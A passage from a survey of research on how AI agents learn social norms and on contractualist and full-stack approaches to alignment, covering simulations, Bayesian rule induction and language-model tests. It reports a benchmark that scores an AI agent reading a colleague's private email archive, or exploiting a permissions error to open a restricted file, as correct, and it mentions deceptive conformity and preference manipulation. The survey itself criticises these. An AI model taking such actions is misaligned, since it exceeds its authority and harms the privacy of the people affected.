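In each interaction, one member of the group is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider will break a rule unless the bystander is a punisher, someone who always punishes breaches. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if he does not. Under a silly rule, the victim gains or loses nothing either way. If θ is the share of punishers in the group, a victim's average payoff under an important rule is

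θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1,

so, leaving aside the costs of enforcement, the group is worth belonging to only if more than half of its members are punishers. Nobody knows θ. Each member starts with two numbers, α and β, which represent punishers and non-punishers already seen, adds 1 to the relevant number after every interaction, and estimates θ as α/(α + β).

In a group where 60% of members are punishers, a long-standing member might have α = 30 and β = 20, so she estimates the share of punishers at 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers her estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59. After some upheaval, her confidence might fall to α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. Her estimate is still 0.6, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and she may leave a group that would have been good for her. Silly rules give her more evidence. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, she sees about ten bystanders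 for every one whose behavior could harm her.

Punishers lose a little payoff in every interaction by signaling that they will punish. A punisher who loses 0.02 each time loses 0.2 over ten interactions. If only one of the ten is important, she gains only 0.1 from it on average, because she is the victim half the time and then gains 0.2. Her losses exceed her gains, so too many silly rules can ruin a group.

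The simulations used 1,000 groups of 100 agents in each setting. When members were confident about θ, the share of punishers, burdensome silly rules made groups shrink and collapse more often. After a shock to that confidence, silly rules helped if they imposed little burden. About 75% of groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. If the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because they could expect to lose by staying.

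These results depend on each member punishing violations of either all rules or none. In practice, someone who complains about a colleague's clothes may ignore the same colleague's theft. The weaker the link between enforcing the two kinds of rule, the less an agent can learn from a dress code's enforcement about whether members will enforce the rules that protect people.

If the link is strong, AI agents could do harm just by ignoring silly rules, because people would then see fewer signs that others still enforce any rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this as a question about self-driving cars among human drivers. They also warn that an agent which considers all enforced rules equally important will make bad choices when it cannot follow them all, since it might give up a safety rule as readily as a dress code.

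### Early experiments with learning agents

In the model, agents had fixed roles as punishers or non-punishers. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a fuller study in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

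The agents collected berries in a simulated world. One kind was poisonous, but the harm was delayed, so agents had trouble connecting it to the berry. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it carried a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing marked agents. In other groups, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

Agents learned to avoid the poison better when it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. Groups with the additional, pointless taboo did better still. The extra offences gave agents more practice at punishing, and agents learned to comply only after others had learned to punish. Silly rules have a different benefit in *Legible Normativity*, where they help agents estimate how many others enforce the rules. The researchers built the taboos into the environment, so the study shows how agents learn to enforce and obey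 given rules but provides less evidence about how they could discover unfamiliar ones.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2023) studies agents without built-in taboos. Each agent could see every act of punishment in the group and used these acts to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent earned an internal reward for punishing in line with its predictions. Groups developed shared patterns of punishment, which under some conditions helped them solve collective action problems. The agents needed no access to one another's goals or rewards, so the method could suit agents from different developers. But it needs a public record of sanctions, which could miss the disapproval people often show by quietly keeping away.

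### Inferring rules by Bayesian updating

Trial and error can take millions of steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, had agents reason about rules directly. Their setting is a Markov game, which consists of

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, depending on the current state and everyone's actions;
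- a reward function for each agent, which represents what it wants.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms. A norm is a function that looks at an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it broke the norm. Each agent has a degree of belief in every possible norm, and a cost that it attaches to breaking a norm it believes in. For a single norm, the agent's reward becomes

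new reward = old reward − belief in the norm × cost of breaking it × (1 if broken, 0 if not).

The key assumption is that everyone else follows one shared set of norms while also pursuing their own interests. A learner can then treat behaviour that goes against self-interest as evidence of a norm. By Bayes' rule,

new belief ∝ chance of the observed action if the norm holds × old belief,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The chance of an action depends on its value to the agent that takes it. An action worth *Q* has a probability proportional to e^*Q*, so agents usually choose the better action but sometimes do not.

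Suppose a learner watches a neighbour reach an apple on someone else's land. Taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0. If a norm against taking it subtracts 3, taking it is worth −2.

| | Chance of walking past | Chance of taking the apple |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm holds** | 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.88 | 0.12 |
| **No norm** | 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 | 0.73 |

The learner starts with a belief of 0.05 that the norm holds, and the neighbour walks past. The new belief is

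(0.88 × 0.05) / (0.88 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15.

If the learner sees the same thing four more times, its belief rises to 0.36, then 0.65, 0.86 and 0.95. A single theft after that would lower it to about 0.76.

The experiments used a world with apple fields, private plots and a river that had to be cleaned for the apples to keep growing. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and one learner watched these agents and considered 68 possible norms. Within 300 steps, the learner had accepted 83% of the norms in force on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were in force. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55% of the river was dirty, because the agents always cleaned the river before it got that bad and so never moved in those conditions.

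The learner also missed a norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners around the map to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this norm was only about 0.4.

In a further experiment, agents died and were replaced by new ones with no knowledge of the norms. A prohibition on overharvesting survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties specific to a role disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, because each newcomer had few others in its role to learn from.

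### Tests on language models

Language models already contain a great deal of knowledge about existing norms. Leibo and colleagues recall the old AI safety problem of getting a cleaning robot to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. A language model can already predict which of these somebody is likely to want back. The household stories that He, Ranathunga and colleagues used to test GPT-4 also drew on this kind of knowledge. Normative competence also requires learning norms that were absent from the training data.

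Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested this in *Reading the Room* (2026) with a small community of language models that debated difficult exam questions. Two established members, both GPT-5 Nano, followed an invented norm, such as including a smiley face in every message or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". They shared their reasoning with a newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, only if its message followed the norm. Otherwise they answered "No response." without explaining why. Seeing their reasoning improved the newcomer's answers, so it had good reason to learn the norm.

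Newcomers that simply remembered their last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norms, even when the researchers used one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a second step in which a model compares the newcomer's draft with earlier debates and edits the draft to fit. The module helped, but the results depended heavily on the type of norm.

| Type of norm | Example | Average rate of compliance |
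|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Replace a word throughout | "velmish" for "a" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

The choice of model for the module mattered too. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35%.

In the next test, the established members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to include a particular symbol, while individual members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". A module inferred that every response had to contain all four. Models that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits. Modules designed to check which messages had met with silence still copied habits, but somewhat less.

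Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside. A traveller who cannot tell which part of a greeting matters will probably copy all of it. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited responses to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for the answer. In a study they cite, preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The models kept copying, and for nearly all of them both accuracy and compliance with the norm fell sharply. With Gemma 4 31B in the module, both dropped by more than half.

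Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it a community enforces. The experiment with costs supports this, though poor counting may explain part of the result, because models that rarely manage to use a word exactly twice may also struggle to keep within 200 words. Most of the models were small, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about the most capable ones.

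### Norms that leave no trace

A critic can object that no amount of watching would be enough to learn a community's norms, because behaviour does not show which norms produced it. If all four agents in the pool game contribute, they may be following a norm, avoiding the fine or trying to help one another. An observer could not tell which until something changed, such as the registrar going offline.

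An agent can learn a norm by watching for punishment only when someone breaks it. In *Legible Normativity*, outsiders can see who would punish them and comply whenever they would be punished, so nobody is ever punished. Similarly, in real communities, the norms people follow most consistently produce the fewest punishments to learn from. A new employee could work in an office for years without seeing anyone reprimanded for opening a colleague's letters.

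The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask about the norms. Hadfield gives the example of a graphic designer hired to draw German soldiers in 1943, who would find out what the pictures were for before deciding whom to show in them. Wynn and colleagues deliberately ruled out asking in their test, because an agent that is told the rule in words only has to follow instructions. Their test is therefore harder than many real situations, in which newcomers can read a list of rules or question a moderator.

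People's statements can also mislead an agent. Leibo and colleagues show this with people who mention only their first choice. Suppose half of an office wants reports to be formal and half wants them chatty, while everyone's second choice is plain English. An agent that hears only first choices will learn to write in either a formal or a chatty style, and either one is the last choice of half the office. It would do better to ask people to rank all three styles.

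### Knowing a norm without being bound by it

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's equation separates what an agent believes from what it cares about. A learner with a belief of 0.95 that a norm forbids taking an apple, and a cost of 3 for violating the norm, expects to lose 2.85 by taking an apple worth 1, so it leaves the apple alone. If the cost is 0, the learner is just as sure that the norm exists but takes the apple. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan studied only how agents learn norms, partly because designers can often build in the motive to comply. Building in that motive is easy in a simulation but much harder in a language model, whose developers cannot be sure which goals it has learned.

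In Hadfield's theory, agents follow norms because of what they expect others to do. But an agent that is good at predicting punishment can also predict when there will be none, so normative competence could make a badly motivated agent more dangerous. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that this competence could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier.

Leibo and colleagues are less troubled by agents that follow norms without believing in them. They observe that many people only act as if they agreed with their society's rules, out of habit, self-interest or fear of the law, and that societies still function. This is a fair answer for conduct that others can see, but it doesn't help with an agent that handles accounts nobody checks. In that case, either the agent has to care about the norm or someone has to improve the checks.

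### Communities that disagree

An agent also has to decide whose norms to learn. Blunt criticism may seem honest in one office of a company and rude in another, and an assistant that serves both cannot satisfy everyone. Leibo and colleagues would let each community adapt its own version of the assistant, while the developer of the underlying model maintains basic safety limits for all of them. But they also argue that supposedly neutral principles contain the moral assumptions of whoever writes them, which must also be true of the developer's limits.

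They reject the charge that this is relativism. They say that the contents of norms vary, but that researchers can rigorously study which institutions keep conflicts from escalating. The framework can therefore judge institutions by how well they contain conflict, though this is a standard of peace more than of justice. Leibo's team acknowledged in 2024 that people once considered slavery appropriate, which leaves open whether an agent should follow such norms.

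Hadfield would turn to institutions to settle disagreements, since she thinks that is their purpose. That works if everyone recognises the same institution. When a platform's moderators permit something that a court has forbidden, the agent needs another rule for which one prevails. States have developed such rules over centuries, but informal communities often have none.

The experiments so far avoid this problem by giving the learner a single community with settled norms. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, the assumption that everyone shares the same norms can hide a disagreement. Suppose that half of the agents firmly believe in leaving other people's apples alone, the other half do not, and the two groups look alike. With the numbers used above, each refusal multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3, and each theft multiplies them by about 0.16. One of each cuts the odds roughly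 in half, so after enough such pairs the learner will be almost certain that the norm doesn't exist. It will then take the apples and offend half of its neighbours. The learner could avoid this mistake if the two groups looked different, because the model allows norms that apply only to agents with a certain appearance.

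## Roles and rules justified by agreement

An agent that learns a community's norms will learn the bad ones along with the good, and those norms give it little guidance when two communities disagree. Contractualists therefore hold that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as courier, tutor or hiring assistant, and that everyone affected should be able to agree to those standards. One argument for this view starts from ordinary contracts, which never cover everything that can happen.

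### The gaps in a contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. They explain that contracts between people rarely specify what to do in every situation, and that reward functions leave similar gaps. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the point to language models. A complete contract for one would have to assign the right reward to every possible answer to every possible prompt, and there are far too many of both.

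Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a block of flats. It earns 10 points for each parcel, minus 1 for each minute the trip takes. One day a child's bicycle is in the corridor. If the robot pushes past, it scratches the bicycle, takes 4 minutes and earns 6 points. A detour takes 7 minutes and earns 3, so the robot pushes past. The designer could subtract 5 points for damaging a bicycle, which would make the detour the better choice. But if somebody later leaves a tray of seedlings in the corridor, the formula has no penalty for crushing them.

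A human courier on the same pay would lean the bicycle against the wall, just as the worker in Hadfield's example walks around a vase. The law on damage to property, her employer's expectations and the residents' customs supply the missing terms. Under a traditional test in English law, a judge will also read a term into a contract if it is so obvious that both sides would have said "of course" to a bystander who suggested it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can use these outside sources to fill in an incomplete instruction.

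They also argue that many preferences come from that structure. The courier may prefer to move the bicycle carefully because she can predict how the residents would react if she didn't. A system that learned only her preferences would miss the norm behind them.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. A designer who can't list every object in the corridor may therefore do better to reward speed only weakly.

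### From preferences to roles

In a 2022 talk, *What Should AI Owe To Us?*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, who later worked with Oldenburg on Bayesian rule induction, extended the idea from contracts to social contracts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Tan wrote with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, develops the case against treating preferences as basic. Together they make roughly this argument:

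1. People work out their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Someone who is deciding whether to attend a friend's concert weighs the friendship against a need for rest, and only then prefers to go or stay.
2. A record of preferences leaves out those reasons, so it is a poor guide when circumstances change.
3. A system that satisfies one person's preferences may harm other people. A single system that satisfied everyone's combined preferences would need a common scale for them, and people would have to trust whoever ran it.
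4. AI systems already do many different jobs for individuals, companies and governments, and they will probably continue to.
5. Among people, roles govern such a variety of jobs, and each role has its own standards. An energy grid should treat all citizens equitably, while a personal assistant should protect its user's privacy but refuse to help the user abuse others.
6. Some existing standards are bad. A standard is justified if the people it affects could agree to it after reasoning together on equal terms.
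7. An AI system should therefore meet the standards of its role that pass this test.

When people form preferences as they go along, there is also a risk of manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's preferences by changing what they want. If success is measured only by whether people get what they say they want, a shopping agent that persuades its user to prefer cheaper products will score as well as one that respects the user's own tastes.

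Defenders of preferences can reply that a detailed enough reward function could cover reasons and roles too. Tan accepts that such a function can express almost anything, but doubts that a system trained on rewards would learn a concept like promising well enough to apply it in new situations. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, because it depends on which kind of target a system learns more reliably. Work on thick models of value is meant to record the reasons directly.

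The step from many jobs to many roles is weaker for general-purpose assistants. A courier's role has been shaped by a long history of disputes, but nobody had to decide what an assistant owes its user, the user's employer and a stranger it emails until such assistants existed. Developers have often filled this gap by saying that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *A Matter of Principle*, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that this formula gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. They also think its defenders offer the wrong kind of justification, one that neglects the need to justify a system's actions to the people they affect.

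Tan distinguishes three levels of compliance. With "mere compliance", the robot avoids bicycles because a rule mentions them. With "wilful compliance", it also spares the seedlings, because it has inferred the unstated terms. With "enlightened compliance", it understands what the corridor rules are for and can suggest changing them when they no longer serve that purpose. Tan wants people to approve any such change before the system acts on it.

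### Three kinds of agreement

Whether people "could agree" to a standard depends on what they know when they bargain and what happens if they refuse. Three philosophers have given influential answers:

- **Mutual advantage:** David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), imagines self-interested people who know their own circumstances. They accept a rule only if it leaves them better off than no agreement would.
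- **The veil of ignorance:** John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines people who choose principles without knowing which position in society they will occupy. He argues that they would make the worst position as good as possible.
- **Reasonable non-rejection:** T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. People can do so if it burdens them heavily and an alternative would burden nobody else as much. Each person's complaint counts separately, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one.

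These can lead to different rules for the same case. Suppose the block of flats has one ramp. Dan runs a business from home and receives many parcels, and Carla uses a wheelchair. At present the robots use the ramp as they like, and the resulting jams delay both Dan and Carla. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each fares.

| Rule | Dan | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30 | 4 |
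| Robots keep to one side of the ramp | 32 | 6 |
| Robots wait while anyone is on the ramp | 27 | 14 |
| Robots use the ramp only at night | 16 | 15 |

Gauthier's test favours keeping to one side, the only rule that makes both Carla and Dan better off than they are now. Rawls's test favours restricting the robots to the night, because the worse-off person then has 15, more than under any other rule. Scanlon's test favours making the robots wait. Carla can reject keeping to one side because, compared with waiting, it leaves her 8 worse off and Dan only 5 better off, and she is already much worse off than he is. Dan can reject the night rule because, compared with waiting, it leaves him 11 worse off and Carla only 1 better off.

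Each result depends on further assumptions. Gauthier does not let people bargain from advantages they gained by making others worse off, so Carla could argue that the right starting point is a building without robots. If she would have 13 there, keeping to one side would make her worse off and would no longer pass Gauthier's test. Rawls meant his method for a society's basic institutions, not for rules about using a ramp. The economist John Harsanyi also used a kind of veil, but thought people behind it would choose the highest average, which here means making the robots wait (20.5). Scanlon's test requires judging which complaints are reasonable, and people who disagree about the rule may also disagree about that.

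Contractualists therefore have to choose a kind of agreement before they can use it to justify anything. They can't rely on a simple vote either. In a comment on Tan's talk, a reader called phillchris pointed out that 60% of the public could vote to exploit the other 40%, while requiring unanimity might never produce a decision. Scanlon's test would block the exploitation, but real procedures for choosing rules have to deal with both exploitation and deadlock.

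### Cheap rules and simulated bargains

A courier can't call a meeting about every bicycle. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort on it only when the effort is worthwhile. They draw on research suggesting that people do this in their own moral thinking. The methods vary in how the agreement comes about and how much it covers:

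| What the agreement covers | Real people bargain | A system simulates the bargain | A system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | The affected people negotiate | It works out what each person would accept | It follows a precedent |
| How much weight each person's welfare gets | Health bodies set priorities for spending | It infers what weight people would think an action gives them | It applies weights fixed earlier |
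| A rule for many cases | A legislature debates a law | It asks what would happen if everyone followed the rule | It follows the rule |

Real negotiation over a single case comes closest to the ideal but takes the most effort. Following a stored rule is the easiest and least accurate method. *Contractual AI* similarly proposes that chatbots combine fast, rigid judgments with slower, more flexible ones.

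Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of an agreement by the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together what each person gains compared with no agreement. The system then chooses the method that maximises

expected product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method.

Suppose a stored rule would give two people gains of 2 each, for a product of 4, with almost no effort. If a simulated bargain would find an arrangement worth 3 to each, the product would rise to 9, and the simulation would be worth running as long as the effort it takes, measured on the same scale, is less than 5.

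For the ramp, this formula gives the same result as Gauthier's approach. Keeping to one side gives each person a gain of 2, while the other rules leave Dan worse off than he is now, so he would not agree to them. The formula therefore favours whoever does well without an agreement. Levine and colleagues say much of their account would also work with other standards, including Scanlon's.

The subtraction also causes a technical problem. Normally, the arrangement with the highest Nash product does not depend on the units used to measure each person's gains, which is useful because nobody knows how to compare one person's gains with another's. But if Dan's gains are measured in units half the size, the product doubles while the amount subtracted stays the same, so a simulation that was not worth running may become worthwhile. A designer therefore has to fix a common scale for everyone's gains.

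### Tests with language models

Levine and colleagues tested whether prompts could make language models reason in these ways. They developed the prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to do something to the property of a neighbour who can't be reached. In the hard cases, the offer is over $1 million and the damage is slight, such as replacing one flower with a plastic one. In the easy cases, the offer is less than $20 and the damage is serious, such as pouring concrete down the drains. They counted refusal as correct in the easy cases and acceptance in the hard ones, reasoning that the neighbour would consent to a deal that benefited everyone.

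The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half easy and half hard. In one of the hard stories, an AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is away and can't be reached. Without the email, the team may lose a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security, which would hurt Chloe as well. Retrieving the email counted as the correct answer. Four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) judged the stories under four prompts. Effort was measured as the amount of text each model produced.

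| Prompt | Effort | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Very low | Nearly perfect | Noticeably less accurate |
| Apply familiar rules | Low | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy |
| Simulate a bargain | Highest | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Choose between rules and a bargain | Low for most easy cases, higher for hard ones | Nearly perfect | High accuracy |

The last prompt told models to simulate a bargain if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and to use a rule otherwise. This prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

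The experiment shows that models can follow these instructions and save effort on simple cases, but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting judgments are right. The researchers defined the correct answer as the one that brings mutual benefit, which is what the bargaining prompt told the models to look for. In every hard case, that answer was to break the rule. Even the benefit is sometimes doubtful. Hank may spend the stranger's money however he likes, so his neighbour gains nothing unless Hank decides to share it.

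The bargaining prompt also instructed models to assume that their answer need not set a precedent. This assumption suits a single dispute between neighbours better than it suits software. If thousands of assistants open private archives whenever they predict consent, they are in effect following a policy, and people would no longer know that their archives were private. Chloe might accept one retrieval but reject that policy. Considering what would happen if everyone followed a rule, one of the methods in the table, would reveal this problem, but the experiment did not include that method.

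Another of the hard stories rewards an agent for using a permissions error to read a restricted file. Developers who want agents to stay within their authority would mark that answer wrong. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues more generally that AI systems built on contractualist and related moral theories may pose safety risks, and that safety should come before moral alignment. A designer could follow this advice by letting an agent use imagined bargaining to decide how to use its permissions, but never whether to exceed them.

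Simulated bargaining seems more useful for interpreting rules. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it, enforcing the ban protects nobody. An AI system that knew about the agreement and understood the purpose of the ban could recommend an exception. The neighbours have actually agreed, so the system only has to work out what their agreement means for the rule.

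### Designing roles under rapid change

Role-based alignment requires somebody to design the roles, and one reader who commented on Tan's talk objected that the social sciences are not advanced enough for this. Tan had cited Confucius, who taught that a state is in order when rulers, ministers, fathers and sons each act according to their roles. The reader saw China as a warning instead. When the industrial revolution made the European powers much stronger, China failed to design new roles and institutions in response, and decades of conflict ended in a form of government that caused suffering on a huge scale. The reader argued that AI would be harder still, because change will come faster and because AI systems differ so much from people that past experience is a poor guide. Treating AI systems as maximisers of expected utility at least gives researchers well-understood mathematics to build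 on.

Tan's closest answer was a reply to someone else, who doubted that rules made for people would work in a society of octopuses. Tan expected AI systems to spend the near to medium term mostly helping people with existing tasks, where existing laws and norms, or extensions of them, would be enough. Societies could gradually bring AI into roles they already understood and adjust the rules as they learned. Tan called this "a big 'if'" and accepted that a sharper transition would make the worry much more serious, but said it would make alignment with preferences even harder.

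China's history alone does not show the task is hopeless, because Japan faced the same powers and rebuilt its army, schools and legal system within a few decades. But Japan could copy foreign models that already worked, and no country has a working set of roles for AI agents. Tan's gradual approach would have to produce such roles, starting with jobs like the courier's. It offers less help with jobs no person has ever done, such as negotiating with ten thousand suppliers at once.

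### Agreement that nobody gave

Chloe never agreed to let anyone read her email. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know its value. If you find out on Tuesday that it is worth far more, your willingness to sell on Monday doesn't oblige you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

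Contractualists usually reply that imagined agreement is a test of reasons and doesn't bind anyone as a signature does. If Carla couldn't reasonably reject a rule for the ramp, that shows the rule treats her fairly, whether or not anyone asked her. This is a good reply when choosing which rule to adopt, but it doesn't help much when an agent wants to set aside someone's existing right, as in the archive case, because the right includes the power to refuse for bad reasons or none. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent, but only when treatment can't wait and they know of no refusal. An AI agent could work under similar limits, act only where it can undo the effects, and tell the person afterwards.

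The simulation may also be wrong about the people in it. When an agent lacks information about someone, Levine and colleagues would let it make reasonable assumptions, which will be least accurate for people with unusual values. The agent may also work for one of the parties, as in Chloe's case, where the assistant that speaks for her belongs to the director who wants the email. Levine and colleagues did not test the accuracy of such simulations in their experiment, because Chloe was not a real person who could say what she would have accepted.

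Small error rates matter when agents act often. Suppose nine people in ten would welcome an intrusion and gain 10 from it, while the tenth would object and lose 20. The average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so an agent that considers only the average will go ahead every time. After a thousand decisions, about a hundred people will have suffered an intrusion they would have refused. They can correct what the agent assumes about them only if they find out what it did and have somewhere to complain.

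Asking people directly reduces this problem but brings back the risk of manipulation. Tan warns that a system that helps people deliberate about norms might steer them towards the norms that are easiest for it to satisfy, much as recommendation algorithms can shape what their users want. Tan therefore suggests keeping the systems that propose new norms separate from those that must comply with them.

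## Changing AI systems and human institutions together

In Chloe's case, the assistant that judged what she would accept belonged to the director who wanted her email. A more accurate simulation would not change whom the assistant worked for. Advocates of joint reform argue that an AI system that serves its operator faithfully will do harm if the operator has bad incentives, so they want to redesign AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments that use them.

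*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for changing AI systems and institutions together. The "stack" is the series of systems between a person and a market, such as an app, the company that owns it and the company's investors. Full-stack alignment means aligning all of these at the same time with what people value.

### From connection to quarterly revenue

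The main example is someone who joins a social media platform to feel connected to other people. The recommendation system records engagement, such as clicks. The company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

An example with invented numbers shows why nobody in this chain corrects the mistake. Suppose Mia wants to keep up with old friends. The platform can show her either news from them or an endless series of short clips, and advertisers pay it 1 cent for each minute she spends on the platform.

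| | Friends' news | Endless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 15 | 50 |
| Revenue a day | 15 cents | 50 cents |
| How well it serves her wish (0 to 10) | 8 | 3 |

A recommendation system trained to increase viewing time chooses the clips. Mia opens the app every day either way, so the problem doesn't show up in the count of daily users, and investors see revenue more than triple. Making the system more faithful to the company would only make it choose the clips more reliably. As in the pool game, a manager who acted well alone would end up worse off, because switching to friends' news would give up 70% of the revenue from Mia, and the manager might lose the job.

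The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives parallels from other fields. Schools reduce a love of learning to test scores, and health care reduces a patient's well-being to billable procedures. Edelman and colleagues add that people can lose sight of a shared goal once a simple measure dominates the debate. If politicians and parents discuss only test scores, nobody proposes a school that aims to produce creative citizens. Regulation could correct such failures, but it takes years or decades, and technology changes much faster.

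### What preferences leave out

Edelman and colleagues blame these failures partly on how designers represent what people care about. Designers usually rank outcomes or use a utility function that gives each outcome a number. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) observes that alignment strategies tend to assume that preferences are concrete expressions of values. But a record of Mia's behaviour shows only that she kept watching clips, not whether she did so out of enjoyment, habit or loneliness.

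Rankings also hide what people disagree about. One group may put free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another reverses the order to protect people's dignity. The rankings make this look like a difference in taste, although each side has reasons that the other could answer. Preference models also have difficulty representing social meaning. Applause expresses appreciation because audiences treat it that way, but a preference model can only account for clapping through a private reward or some benefit it brings.

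Defenders of preferences can point out that economists have extended the basic model. Some exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Others correct choices for known biases, or include preferences about preferences, such as people wishing they wanted to scroll less. Edelman and colleagues reply that each extension relies on a judgement that cannot come from preferences, such as which conditions distort a choice. They also argue that researchers can ask about only a tiny fraction of possible comparisons, and need some theory of value to choose which ones.

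This reply shows that preferences are not enough on their own, but not that designers should give them up. One of the group's own examples of a better model, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method for learning norms, adds norms to an ordinary utility function. So in practice, the two sides seem to disagree more about what to add to utility functions, and whether to state the additions openly, than about whether to use them.

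### What plain text leaves out

The newer method is to write values in ordinary language and have a language model interpret them. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the ideas does some of both. The word "helpful" does not determine which of these the model should choose. If the developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start to refuse all medical questions. When the model gives a bad answer, it is also hard to tell which principle, or which combination, caused it.

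Plain text also doesn't restrict what people can submit. When researchers asked members of the public to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, one of the results was "The AI should be fun". People may contribute political slogans, which reveal which side they are on but not what they care about.

Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from this criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. But a developer can add such procedures to a constitution in plain words, and He, Nadeem and colleagues found that instructions of this kind made models agree more often. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts with an explicit moral structure made models' answers more accurate and coherent. This supports the claim that structure helps, but the prompts supplied that structure as text, so better-organised text may achieve some of what the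 critics of text want.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues call their alternative a thick model of value. The name comes from philosophy, where "cruel" is a thick concept because it both describes an act and condemns it, while "bad" is thin because it only condemns. They set three requirements for such a model:

- **It should resist distortion.** It should separate a wish for connection from compulsive scrolling, and a considered change of mind from the effects of manipulation.
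- **It should represent what people value together**, such as trust within a community, along with shared norms and roles.
- **It should carry over to new situations**, because it includes the reasons behind a value.

They compare a thick model to a type system in programming, which can reject an attempt to add a number to a name before the program runs. It would likewise reject entries that are not values or norms, without dictating which values people should hold. They describe four ways to build in such limits.

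| Way of adding structure | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the subject or format | A value must be part of living well, beyond serving some other end | "Acquire wealth" fails |
| Tie it to a practice | A community must actually treat a norm as binding, or a value must come from facing real moral situations | A passing fashion fails |
| Test its fitness | A value must look good from many points of view, or people must be able to justify a norm to one another | Honesty passes |
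| Require an improvement | A new value must correct an older one or balance it with others | Respect for the listener shows when to put honesty before tact |

A theory can combine all four, and the choice matters because they can give different results. Footbinding would pass a test based only on practice, since whole communities enforced it as a norm, but it would hardly pass one that required people to justify it to the girls whose feet were bound.

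### Building a moral graph

The most developed example predates the theory. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe a method called moral graph elicitation, which has four steps:

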